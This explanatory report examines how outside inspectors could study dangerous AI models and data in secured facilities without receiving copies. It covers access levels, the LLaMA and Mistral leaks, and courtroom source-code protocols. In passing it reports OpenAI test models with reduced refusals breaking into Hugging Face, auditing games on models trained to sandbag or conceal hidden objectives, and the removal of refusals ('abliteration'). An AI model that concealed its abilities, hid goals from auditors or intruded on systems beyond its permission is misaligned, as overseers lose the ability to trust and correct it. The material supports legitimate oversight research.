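# Inspecting dangerous AI artefacts in controlled facilities instead of distributing them

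## What is inspected, and what inspection is meant to replace

Companies that develop advanced AI hold files that could do serious harm if copies circulated freely. The most valuable are the trained models. Governments, academics and independent testers have good reason to examine these files, because otherwise the only account of what a model can do comes from the company that built it and hopes to sell it. The simplest way to let outsiders study a model in depth is to send them a copy, but that may be the wrong thing to do if the model is dangerous. The question is whether they can examine a dangerous AI artefact without receiving a copy.

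"Artefact" here means any digital product of AI development that someone could copy. The custodian is whoever holds the artefact and controls access to it, usually the developer. The inspector is the outside person or body that examines it. Distribution means giving others a copy, either publicly or to selected recipients. Under an inspection-only arrangement, the inspector may examine or test the artefact but does not receive a copy.

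### Weights, checkpoints, hashes and keys

An AI model uses a very long series of numbers, called its weights or parameters, to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. To set these numbers, the developer runs the model on an enormous number of examples while a program adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs improve. RAND, a US research organisation, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities, which is why thieves would want them. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run and alter the model without further help from the developer.

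Training a large model takes a long time, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, as they go. Some checkpoints may date from before the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests.

The weights of a model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes per parameter, fill a file of 2 terabytes (TB), which fits on a portable drive. Rounding each parameter to fit in 4 bits, or half a byte, shrinks the file to 0.5 TB. This rounding, called quantisation, can reduce the model's performance. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, at 810 gigabytes (GB) with 16 bits per parameter and 405 GB with 8.

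Running such a file costs much more than storing it. Solaiman and colleagues assume that an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, has 80 GB of memory and costs about $25,000, and they add roughly a fifth to the model's size for working memory. On those figures, the 2 TB file needs 30 chips, or about $750,000 of hardware, and the 0.5 TB version needs 8, or about $200,000. Most hobbyists could not afford that, but a well-funded criminal group probably could, and renting the chips is cheaper than buying them.

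A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. One common method, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes whether the file holds a page of text or 2 TB of weights, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different result. An inspector who records the hash of the file she tested can later check whether another file is identical. The check recognises only exact copies, so the 0.5 TB version of the example model has a different hash from the 2 TB version, even though users would regard them as much the same model.

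An encryption key is a secret number, often also 32 bytes long, that a program uses to scramble a file and later restore it. A thief who copies a well-encrypted file without the key cannot use it. Encryption therefore reduces part of the problem of guarding 2 TB to guarding 32 bytes. The rest of the problem remains because a computer usually has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model.

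### The artefacts and the harm they could do

The weights of frontier models (the most capable of their time) come first, because a single file carries every ability the model has. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, fears that people could use powerful models with freely available weights for cyberattacks or biological attacks, though his primary concern is that authoritarian governments might build stronger models than the US. In The Decoder's July 2026 report *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, he argues that capable models could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while building a defence would take years. His company sells access to closed models, and critics accuse it of talking down free competitors, so his estimate of the danger should be discounted somewhat. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls open-weights models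 a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities. The case for inspection without distribution concerns the models that have such capabilities.

Developers also keep variants that refuse less, because a tester who wants to know whether a model can break into computers learns little if the model declines to try. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, OpenAI said in July 2026 that models it was testing internally with "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes" had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. A copy of such a variant would spare a malicious user the work of removing the refusals. That work may be less of an obstacle than one would hope. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search word "abliterated",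 the usual slang for a model whose refusals somebody has removed. A custodian should therefore guard a dangerous model that still refuses harmful requests about as closely as a variant that refuses less.

Biological design models learn from protein or genetic sequences and propose new ones. Researchers want to use them to design medicines and enzymes, but they might also help someone modify a toxin or a virus. Many are far smaller than a frontier language model, so the price of hardware is less of a barrier to anyone who obtains a copy.

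Hazardous test sets are questions and answers that testers use to measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A good set concentrates on the steps where amateurs fail, so its answer key is itself hazardous. If the set leaked, the questions could also end up in the training data of later models, whose scores would then be of little use.

Incident records are the logs of what a model did when something went wrong. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI said its models had exploited a zero-day, a software flaw for which no fix yet exists. A full log of such an episode could show a reader how to repeat it. Unlike weights, these records become much less dangerous as engineers fix the flaw and users change their passwords.

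Keeping the file in the building protects a large artefact much better than a small one. Nobody can memorise 2 TB of weights, but an inspector can remember a test question, or the gist of a software flaw, after reading it once.

### The range of release options

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, break access down into the part of the model on offer, what a person may do with it, and which group of people gets it. A company might let the public chat with a model, let a government institute fine-tune it (train it further on new examples), and let only its own staff read the weights. The main arrangements look like this:

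| Arrangement | Who holds a copy | What the outsider can do | Can the custodian end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Anyone who downloads it | Run, study and alter the model on any suitable hardware | No |
| Sharing with selected partners | The custodian and each partner | The same, within the terms of a licence or contract | Only if every partner complies |
| Access over an interface | The custodian alone | Send inputs and receive outputs, sometimes fine-tune | Yes |
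| Inspection on the custodian's premises | The custodian alone | Whatever the custodian permits, up to reading the weights | Yes, except for what the inspector already knows |

Developers combine these and move between them. The NTIA, the US Department of Commerce's telecommunications agency, describes staged release, in which a developer gives out components gradually so that risks can show up at one stage before the next begins.

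Sharing with a partner can involve heavy security. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer it had moved to a classified network. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes a press account in which an OpenAI representative delivered the weights in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. This is still distribution, because a second institution now has the weights and their security depends on whichever institution protects them less well.

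Inspection-only arrangements depend on separating how deeply someone can examine a model from whether they hold a copy of it. The table is therefore not a scale from open to closed with inspection at the closed end, and Kembery and colleagues warn that talk of a "spectrum" can mislead in this way. In the last two rows, a remote paying customer may see only the model's answers, while an inspector in a locked room might read every weight.

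### Why nobody can recall a public release

The NTIA explains that a developer who publishes weights can no longer withdraw access or moderate what people do with the model. Hugging Face can take down a model's page, but people who have already downloaded the file can share it by other routes. The French company Mistral itself published its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Safeguards built into a model are also unreliable after release, because recipients can remove them by fine-tuning and share the result.

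Large models tend to run in commercial data centres, as the NTIA points out, and this affects how well takedown requests work. Someone running the 2 TB example on 30 rented chips depends on a provider that could cut off access. But this only limits use of the model and doesn't recover the distributed copies, and quantisation and cheaper chips weaken the limit every year.

The NTIA notes that most research on what such models can do concerns models that their developers have already released, so proof that a release was dangerous may arrive only after it has happened. I think this is a better argument for inspection than any particular forecast of catastrophe. It holds even for someone who expects most releases to turn out fine, because a developer who lets outsiders examine a model first can still publish it a month later.

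### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Sharing with selected recipients looks like a way around this problem. Two older cases show how it can fail.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. It offered the models under a noncommercial licence and promised to grant access case by case to academic researchers and others. About a week later, a user of the message board 4chan made the models public by posting a BitTorrent link to the entire package, as deeplearning.ai recounts in *Runaway LLaMA*. At 2 bytes per parameter, the largest model is about 130 GB, a modest download. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) adds that Meta had also approved government organisations, and that it did not intend to give up its open research after the leak.

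After the leak, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta (US Senate, 2023), asking how many researchers it had approved and what had prevented them from passing the model on. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering an interface, or letting researchers run the model in a "more limited sandbox" of Meta's own. These alternatives are close to inspection without distribution, but the letter came three months after LLaMA leaked. Most of the harms it described were still predictions, and the actual uses it mentioned included automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. The episode is therefore good evidence that Meta lost control of the file, but weak evidence of how much harm such a loss causes.

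In January 2024, a user named "Miqu Dev" uploaded an unfamiliar 70-billion-parameter model, later confirmed to be Mistral's, to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The leaked copy was quantised and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace a file but did not stop the upload. Somebody soon produced an unquantised version, and a search for files with the original's hash would have missed both. Mensch said that Mistral had distributed this old model "quite openly", so the case is a poor test of what a careful company could achieve with its partners.

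Neither case specifically concerns an auditor, as Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish acknowledge. They use both leaks to argue for inspection in secure rooms, and they treat all sharing of weights alike. Treating it alike seems right, because a file on an auditor's disk is as easy to copy as one on a customer's. Each additional recipient also adds people who might copy the file, and it takes only one of them to leak it.

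### Structured access, and how an inspector differs from a customer

Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) is the standard source for the idea of letting people use a model without handing it over. It starts from the observation that a model is both information, in the form of a file that people can read and copy, and a tool that does things when it runs. A developer can therefore let people use the tool without giving them the file. An early example in the paper is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI kept on its own servers. Approved users sent text over an interface, and OpenAI could watch for misuse, change the rules and cut people off.

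Shevlane argues against the alternative of publishing some of the information and withholding the rest, because no partial release gives people only the good uses. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to write anything. Users could not use the chatbot at all unless they replaced the missing code, and those who found a substitute online had the complete chatbot.

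Ordinary customer access is already a form of structured access, but inspectors may need more. Customers get the finished product with its safeguards on, while an inspector may need to test a variant without refusals or a checkpoint that the developer never released. Safeguards also cannot easily distinguish an investigator from an attacker. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, the guardrails on advanced closed models misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to models with open weights. Volkov and colleagues add that tests confined to inputs and outputs tend to be shallow, which affects how much of a model an inspector needs to see.

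Customers and inspectors also differ in what they take away. A customer pays for outputs and may do almost anything with them. If an inspector gets a model to produce a working attack, that output perhaps should never leave the room. Her employer needs a finding, such as whether the model can do this and how reliably. Shevlane discusses a related idea, structured transparency, using the example of a sniffer dog, which signals that a bag contains explosives without revealing anything else about the contents. Inspection-only access needs some structured transparency as well as control over the tool.

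He also sketches how a deeper examination might work remotely. An outside researcher uploads a program that analyses the model's internals, and the developer runs it and returns the results, so the weights stay with the developer. But the researcher has to trust that the developer ran the program on the right model and didn't alter the results.

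## What an inspector needs to see

The access an inspector needs depends on what she is trying to find out. To learn whether a model can write a working cyberattack, she can ask it for one and try the result on a test machine. But if someone trained the model to misbehave when it reads a particular phrase, she could question it for a year without using that phrase. Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed AI researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* and found that poor access often limited the researchers' work, but that the kind of access they needed varied greatly between research areas.

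### From prompts to training data

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes three terms from software testing. With black-box access, an inspector can only send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, and white-box access gives her full access to them, including the weights. Grey-box access covers many arrangements, so it helps to go through the specific things an inspector can do.

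The shallowest form of access is sending prompts, but even this may give an inspector much more than a customer gets. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts questioning checkpoints or variants that refuse less as black-box access. It also includes switching off the filters, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. In all these cases, the inspector still sees only outputs.

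Many models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A developer can show an inspector the raw text or only a summary. The raw text can help her tell whether a model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it decided not to. But it isn't fully reliable evidence. Casper and colleagues note that the explanations models give for their decisions often don't match how they reached them.

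An inspector also needs to see the model's output probabilities. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each position it computes a probability for every token it could choose. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with a harmful "Yes" once in 10,000 tries. An inspector who asks 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing that answer, and she would have to ask about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance. If she can read the probabilities, she only has to ask once to see that "Yes" has a probability of 0.0001. The method works best for short answers, because a model can word a long one in many ways, each with its own probability.

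As a model processes text, each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. An inspector who can record them might train a probe, a small program that uses the activations to predict whether, for instance, the model is being deceptive. She can also change the activations while the model is running, which researchers call steering, and see how its behaviour changes.

A gradient measures how much a model's output would change if its input or weights changed slightly. Developers use gradients to train models, and an inspector can use them to search for inputs that make a model fail. This works extremely well on image models, because pixels can change by tiny amounts. Words don't allow such small changes, so the search is harder on language models, but it still finds strings of apparent gibberish that a person would be unlikely to try.

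Fine-tuning lets an inspector find out how the model could behave if someone modified it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. An inspector worried that thieves might steal the weights should test the model both before and after fine-tuning, because the thieves could fine-tune it too.

An inspector may also want to see material that isn't in the model. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. In their example, outside researchers searched widely used training datasets and found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Searching the data was a more direct way to find it than questioning a finished model would have been.

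### White-box work without the weights

An inspector can do everything in this list without holding the weights. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access, which means she can have any process run on the model but cannot copy its parameters. In their list of the techniques each kind of access allows, full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the parameters.

Inspection would work much like the remote examination Shevlane sketched, with the custodian running the inspector's program for her. The program might feed the model 1,000 prompts, record the activations at one layer and train a probe on them. The custodian can first give her a mock model and mock data to develop the program on. The custodian could enforce limits on her access with ordinary access controls or with sealed hardware, which a later section explains.

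This is slower than working on a model directly, and it isn't automatically secure, because the calculations that inspectors want to see can reveal the weights that produced them. Suppose a layer multiplies a list of *n* activations, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*. An inspector who records both *x* and *Wx* for *n* independent inputs can solve for *W*. Each token supplies one such pair, so even if *n* is 10,000, a dozen long prompts could in principle be enough. But Casper and colleagues think that showing an auditor a small subset of the weights is unlikely to do much harm. A rule that inspectors may see anything except weights could therefore let them recover the weights, while forbidding disclosures that are probably safe.

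Charnock and colleagues point out that an outsider can use even output probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design. Casper and colleagues say that how to design interfaces flexible and secure enough for a serious audit is an open research problem.

### Access levels and their risks

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't say what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels in January 2026 to fill the gap. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and time to do the work:

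| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, raw reasoning, checkpoints, variants that refuse less, filters on or off | Basic facts about training data, the model's standing instructions, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 |
| AL2 | Also output probabilities, fine-tuning on the inspector's own data, the filters' responses | Also a detailed description of the company's test methods | At least 20 |
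| AL3 | Also full activations and gradients, more flexible fine-tuning, direct access to the filters | Also a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 |

They match the levels to the Code's standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, though they accept that others may read the Code differently. Including time in the levels was a good idea. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was too short for AL1 regardless of how much of the model they could see. Deeper access also takes longer to use, so an inspector who can study activations for three days may do no better than one who can only prompt the model for a month.

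Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, consider access from the custodian's side. They wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They agree with Charnock and colleagues' earlier taxonomy that fine-tuning and output probabilities belong at AL2, and that deeper access makes results more accurate and increases risk. They took the levels from that taxonomy, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

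The two schemes also define the access levels differently. RUSI puts raw reasoning at AL2, while the original puts it at AL1. RUSI's AL3 includes the weights, whereas the original lists activations and gradients, which a custodian can supply without showing anyone the weights. Two inspectors could both report "AL3 access" and mean different things, so they would do better to list what they were able to do.

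RUSI's main addition is a matrix that sets types of access against types of security risk. A high rating means that the access is a primary route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. Four of the eight rows and four of the eight columns look like this, where a dash means that the authors gave no rating:

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding its capabilities | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards |
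|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium |
| Altering internals | Medium | – | High | High |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low |

The ratings are expert judgements, which the authors call indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Prompts and outputs get a medium rating for theft because someone who collects enough answers can train an imitation of the model on them.

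Hurel and colleagues conclude that altering a model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, is the riskiest kind of access. Charnock and colleagues think that AL2, which also includes fine-tuning, is unlikely to pose significant security risks and is clearly feasible for companies today. Much of this disagreement disappears if the inspector works on a temporary copy. The greatest danger in the matrix is that someone tampers with a model and all its later users get the altered version. If the custodian makes a copy for the inspector, keeps it on the same guarded machines and deletes it afterwards, her changes never reach a user. Someone might still steal the copy after the inspector has removed its safeguards, but the original needs much the same protection anyway.

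### Whether deeper access changes the findings

This access is worthwhile only if it helps inspectors find more. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which one group gives a model a flaw and other people try to find it without knowing what it is.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. The organisers gave a language model an objective and trained the model to conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means going after a high score in training instead of doing what the developers wanted. Four teams with different access looked for the objective, and three found it. This is encouraging for inspection in general, but with only four teams it's hard to separate the effect of access from skill or luck.

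A later game allowed a somewhat better comparison, because the same people examined the same models twice with different access. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) is about models that conceal what they can do during a test, which is known as sandbagging. The UK's AI Security Institute ran the game with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team of three or four people had to identify them.

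In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply probes to the activations, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, fewer than expected from random guessing, and named one of the two sandbagging models as the only one fit to deploy. The probes would have led to somewhat better verdicts than the black-box methods, but they gave false alarms and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

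The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models on up to 16 correct answers. It corrected two earlier mistakes, including the one about the model it had wanted to deploy, but changed one correct verdict to a wrong one, so its score rose to two out of five. It ran out of time before training any model on the task where the other sandbagging model was underperforming. The later analysis suggests that this training would have exposed that model.

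Two out of five is still a poor score, but the game produced a more useful result. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the relevant test brought both sandbagging models back to full performance. It sometimes improved the models that weren't sandbagging too, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This often doesn't matter to an inspector judging danger, because she needs to know how capable the model is and can use the higher score either way.

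This evidence calls for some caution. Taylor and colleagues warn that underperformance may be easier to overcome in models deliberately trained to underperform than in a model that does so for its own reasons. Also, only one team investigated the models, and it had already spent 160 hours on them when it got deeper access.

*AuditBench* is a larger test, and its results suggest that seeing more does not always help. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent acting as the inspector investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. With an ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts.

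The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied pieces of text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. Five tools that read or altered activations helped less. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but on models with the toughest training against confessing, they made the agent do between three and four percentage points worse than with chat alone.

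One of the hidden behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Making the model write the user's side of the conversation helped to find it, because the model then invented users who said they were from Anthropic. With that clue, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped to find this behaviour.

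The white-box tools sometimes produced good evidence that the agent did not use well. In a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool detected activity related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. A skilled person might have used this evidence better. The hidden behaviours were also artificial, so the results may not apply to problems that arise by accident in ordinary training.

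Training the model further helped most in the sandbagging game, while a cleverer way of prompting it helped most in *AuditBench*. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the agent in *AuditBench* had no way to fine-tune its targets. Looking at activations helped in some cases in both studies but was the least dependable of the three methods. Both studies relied mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, a model far behind the current frontier, and the tools for reading activations may well improve.

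### When black-box access is enough

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. This access lets the inspector test how the system actually behaves, and the same tests work on models of any design. If a model writes a working attack when asked, the inspector can establish that it has this capability without examining its activations.

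Casper and colleagues agree that black-box tests can show that a failure exists, but object that they can't show that one is absent. For example, if an inspector sends 10,000 randomly chosen prompts and sees no failures, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A service that handles a million similar requests a day could still have up to about 300 failures daily. The estimate also holds only for prompts like the ones she sent, so she can't use it to rule out failures caused by a trigger phrase she never thought of.

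They also give an example of what deeper access might achieve. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a model panders to users by adjusting its answers to their politics. She could ask it many questions while posing as different users, but finding no pandering would be only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. She would have a much stronger case that the model cannot pander in this way if she could show that its activations contain no trace of whether a user is conservative or liberal. This is hard to show, because a probe may find no trace either when the information is absent or when the probe is poor. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect, and the *AuditBench* results suggest that this is still a serious limitation.

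Fixing some of their other complaints doesn't require access to the model's internals. They say that black-box access prevents an inspector from studying a model without its filters, but at AL1 she can switch the filters off. They say that gradients produce stronger attacks, which is true, but they also report that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were computed on an open model and then tried on the closed one. An inspector who can only prompt the closed model can do the same. Several of the authors worked at Apollo Research, which does this kind of evaluation and would benefit from better access, although that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

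*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares black-box evaluation to asking a machine whether it is safe. That seems unfair for tests such as breaking into a practice network, where the inspector can see whether the model succeeds. The comparison fits hidden triggers better, because the inspector depends on whatever behaviour the model happens to show. The paper suggests looking for such triggers in the gradients, which requires at least some access to the model's internals.

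With black-box access, an inspector can therefore establish many dangers, provided that she can turn off the filters and gets a variant of the model that refuses less. She needs more than that to declare a model safe. Deeper access can make that declaration more credible, but no method described here can prove it. If a custodian will grant only one kind of access beyond prompts, the evidence so far favours fine-tuning a temporary copy over viewing the activations.

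The table lists the minimum access an inspector would need to make a reasonable attempt at each of five common questions. She doesn't need her own copy of the weights for any of them.

| Inspection question | Least access | How far to trust the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model carry out a dangerous task? | Prompts to a variant that refuses less, with the filters off (AL1) | A success settles it, but a failure may only mean that the test was poor |
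| How likely is a particular short answer to a given prompt? | Output probabilities (AL2) | Precise for that prompt, no guide to others |
| Does the model have abilities that ordinary tests miss? | Fine-tuning on a temporary copy (AL2) | A better estimate of what the model can do, but no proof that it was hiding anything |
| Did somebody plant a hidden trigger? | Activations and gradients, with the custodian running the inspector's programs (AL3) | May find a trigger, cannot rule one out |
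| Did the developer train the model on hazardous material? | Controlled searches of the training data (AL3) | Good, if the custodian makes all the data available |

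## The inspection facility

An inspector who gets no copy of a model has to go to where the model is or use a terminal that the custodian controls. Lawyers have dealt with a similar problem for years. When one software company sues another, an expert may need to read the other side's source code. To keep her from leaving with it, US courts let her read it in a secured room, on a computer from which she may not copy anything. AI companies have since accepted similar terms for their training data. These rooms are a better guide to an inspection facility than an untested design, because people have used them and complained about them.

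### Source code in a locked room

The owner of the code can vet an expert before she enters the room. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*, a template for lawsuits in the district that includes Silicon Valley, bars experts who are past or current employees of either side or of a competitor. The side hiring the expert must give the owner her CV, a list of everyone who has paid her for work in her field over the past five years, and a list of the cases in which she has testified during that time. The owner has 14 days to object. If the two sides can't agree, a judge can decide, and the owner must prove that the risk of admitting her outweighs the need for her.

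An optional clause bars anyone who has seen the code from working on related patents until two years after the case ends. This limits how they can use what they remember, which physical security cannot do. AI companies similarly fear that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. But copying the rule against past employees would exclude many of the people best qualified to inspect a frontier model, because they have worked for one of the few companies that build them.

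The owner puts the code on a secured computer with no connection to the internet or other computers. The expert can read and search it during office hours. The owner's staff may watch her, but only to check that she isn't copying or transmitting anything. She can request paper copies of limited portions that she needs for a court filing or her report, but not just because she would rather read the code on paper. Her side must keep the pages in a locked area and may not scan them.

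The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Default Standard for Access to Source Code* places the computer with an independent escrow agent, whom both sides pay. The owner has no further access to it while the two sides are gathering evidence, and only two lawyers and two experts from the other side may use it. The owner must also list every file with its MD5 checksum, an older type of hash, so the experts can check that nobody has swapped a file since. An AI facility should use SHA-256 instead, because people can now construct two different files with the same MD5 checksum.

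In a dispute about missing files, the Delaware court can make the owner supply the tools for building the working program from its source code. If an expert then can't build the program, she has good evidence that something is missing. An expert can't check a set of weights in quite this way, but she can at least run the model and compare its answers with those of the version customers use.

Software Litigation Consulting's *Source Code & Software Patents*, a guide for lawyers and experts, says that lawyers often agree to restrictions on source code inspection without fully understanding how they affect the examination. The expert may then be unable to follow a reasonable method. This should interest anyone negotiating an AI inspection. The restrictions can cover small details. In a 2013 case summarised in eDiscovery Law's *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*, the court required EPL's reviewers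 to take notes on an encrypted computer that Apple provided. They also couldn't bring in mobile phones, though Apple promised them a landline.

### A visit to OpenAI's training data

In 2024, authors suing OpenAI over copyright, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, won access to its training data for their representatives. Futurism describes this as the first time OpenAI had let outsiders view the data. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a judge in California approved a secure room and a computer isolated from the internet and other networks.

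The New York Times and other newspapers were suing OpenAI in New York and got their own agreement that October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024) contains the full rules. A visit goes roughly like this:

1. The newspapers give OpenAI the reviewer's name at least five business days before she first sees the data, and five days' notice of any inspection. She signs a non-disclosure agreement.
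2. On arrival she shows government-issued photo identification. She signs a log each day that records when she enters and leaves the room.
3. She leaves her phone, computer, camera and storage drives outside. OpenAI provides a second room nearby, with internet access and no monitoring, where she can talk to her colleagues.
4. She works on a laptop that connects to the computer holding the data and to no unauthorised machine. OpenAI installs tools for viewing and searching. She can ask for others seven days ahead if she has a licence for them, and OpenAI may not refuse unreasonably.
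5. OpenAI's staff may watch her, but only from outside the room and only to prevent recording, copying or transmission.
6. She types her notes on a separate computer. They may include file names and statistics, such as how many times a search term appears, but no training data. She may not encrypt them or write them in code.
7. If she needs an excerpt for a court filing, she saves it in a special folder. OpenAI has seven business days to supply it or object, and a judge settles any dispute that the two sides can't.
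8. At the end of the day, she copies her notes onto a storage device under supervision and takes everything she brought with her.

Reviewers didn't have to stay in the room while a long search ran. If they gave notice, OpenAI had to make a reasonable effort to keep the data available to their programs around the clock, for several days if necessary.

Other AI companies agreed to similar terms. Anthropic did so in the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025), from another case brought by authors. Microsoft accepted nearly the same rules as OpenAI in March 2025, in a second order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025).

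OpenAI's protocol doesn't provide for searching reviewers when they leave. It relies on their being lawyers and experts who could lose their careers and be punished by a judge. That is probably enough for a collection of text whose owner mainly fears embarrassment and competition. It would be far too weak for the weights of a model that could help someone build a weapon, because a foreign government could offer a reviewer more than her career is worth.

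### What the reviewers complained about

About three weeks into their inspection, the newspapers told the judge that nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week had cut off their access for many hours. They said OpenAI had refused some of their software, delayed or botched the installation of other packages, and shut down searches that were still running. Their lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days in the room and were "nowhere near done", although they had already found millions of the newspapers' works in the data. The newspapers asked the judge to make OpenAI identify the works itself.

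OpenAI blamed the reviewers for the disruptions, saying they had overwhelmed the file system with badly formed searches and that the disruptions stopped once they learned to manage the load. It also said they had requested hundreds of irrelevant software packages, including tools for maps and audio and some that didn't exist. OpenAI had built the reviewers a powerful machine to search several hundred terabytes of text and had installed hundreds of tools on it.

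An outsider can't easily tell who was right. On either account, the reviewers depended on their opponent's machine and couldn't repair or replace it when it failed. A custodian can benefit from this just by being slow, without cheating. An AI inspection agreement could reduce the problem by guaranteeing a set number of hours on a working system and adding time for every interruption. A stronger remedy, suggested by Delaware's escrow agent, is to have someone other than the custodian run the machine.

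OpenAI also offered to run some of the newspapers' searches for them. This would have saved the reviewers work, but they would have had to trust OpenAI to search its own data thoroughly for evidence against itself.

A court can also order distribution in place of inspection. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a case in which a court ordered an AI developer to hand over training data under a security protocol that the court kept out of the public record. A custodian of a dangerous artefact would want to avoid such an order, so it has a reason to make inspection work well enough that judges see no need for one.

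### A stricter room

The opinion piece by Volkov and colleagues, which used the LLaMA and Mistral leaks to argue for secure rooms, bases those rooms on the sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs) where US officials read secret documents. Visitors to a SCIF typically surrender their phones and other belongings at the entrance. The walls block sound and radio signals, armed guards protect the building, and staff regularly search the room for devices left behind. In the proposed rooms, an auditor could work freely with full access to the model.

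There is also some precedent for guarded rooms in civilian lawsuits. *Case Protective Order* (2018), from a federal court in California, provides for a "Secure Facility" with security personnel, though most of the details are hidden in the published version.

Volkov and colleagues also propose a less strict measure, a locked-down laptop with no USB ports, printer connection or video output. Its operating system would do little more than verify the user's identity and connect her to the company's research system. She could take in only what appears on the screen and send only what she types. Copying out the 2 TB of weights from the earlier example by hand, at five characters a second, would take her more than 12,000 years, though a camera pointed at the screen would be much faster. The company's software could also look for unusual activity and lock the laptop remotely.

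If inspectors used a secured laptop at home, nobody would be there to notice if they photographed the screen, so the laptop makes more sense inside a secured room than as a substitute for one. OpenAI's protocol already combines the two. A facility for inspecting weights could do the same and add searches and shielding.

Volkov and colleagues see two main drawbacks, the expense of building and maintaining the room and the inconvenience of working there. They think secure rooms could "easily be cost-effective" in cities with many AI companies and at universities, and they suggest borrowing existing rooms or setting up temporary ones. But they give no figure for either drawback. They leave to future work whether the room would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20%, by a factor of 2 or by a factor of 10.

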